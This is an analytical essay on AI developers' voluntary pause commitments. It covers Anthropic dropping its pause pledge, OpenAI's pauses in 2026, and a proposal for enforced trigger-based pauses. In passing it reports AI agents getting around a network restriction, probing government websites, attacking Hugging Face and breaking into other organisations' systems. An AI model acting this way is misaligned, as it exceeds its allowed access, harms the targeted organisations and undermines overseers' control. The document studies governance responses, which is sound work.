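Anthropic's best-known if-then commitment was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. The company dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, which brings it closer to scheduled judgement.

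This is strong evidence that a voluntary commitment may not survive the competitive pressure it is meant to withstand. Competition was always the most likely reason for a company to regret such a pledge. Mengesha and colleagues had argued more generally that commercial rivalry tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless somebody verifies and enforces it.

Anthropic's change is easier to defend if a pause by one company would only let a less careful rival take the lead. In that case, the original pledge rested on an assumption that one company pausing on its own would make people safer. Dewar's method would have revealed this assumption when the company wrote the pledge, and the company could have stated then what it would do if a rival caught up. Changing a policy openly is also better than quietly ignoring it. Still, people who had relied on the pledge in their own plans lost a protection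 they could not replace.

OpenAI's pauses in August are mixed evidence that if-then commitments work. Reuters reported that when OpenAI announced on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. This looks like an if-then commitment working as intended, since OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development at that level. But OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself.

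On 18 August OpenAI said that it had also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at deployment. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Axios headlined its report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Since the rules needed rewriting, they presumably had not fully anticipated an attack by the company's own agents, so managers had to use their judgement.

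OpenAI's pause in September was broader, and news agencies disagreed about what had prompted it. The Press Trust of India pointed to the agent that got around a network restriction on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. If OpenAI had published a trigger in advance, outsiders would have known which event prompted the pause and what would end it. Instead, OpenAI made ending the pause depend on its own confidence in its safeguards.

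A company can evidently stop without having promised to, as Anthropic also did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, reports that the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But these decisions came after both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Deciding to stop after an accident may be good enough for harms that a company can repair, but not for the theft of model weights, which no pause can reverse.

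Governments and companies could combine the two approaches by having a trigger start a short, fixed pause, then letting people decide what happens next. Suppose outside testers report that a model can break into hospital networks unaided. The developer would have to cut the model's access to the internet for 14 days while an independent panel checked the finding. If the panel confirmed it, the developer could restore access only after the model passed a test that both sides had agreed on before the trigger went off. A false alarm would keep the model offline for two weeks, and the pause could start before anyone had settled exactly what the threshold meant. A regulator would need the power to enforce the pause, because a developer that could cancel it alone might do so as soon as a rival caught up.
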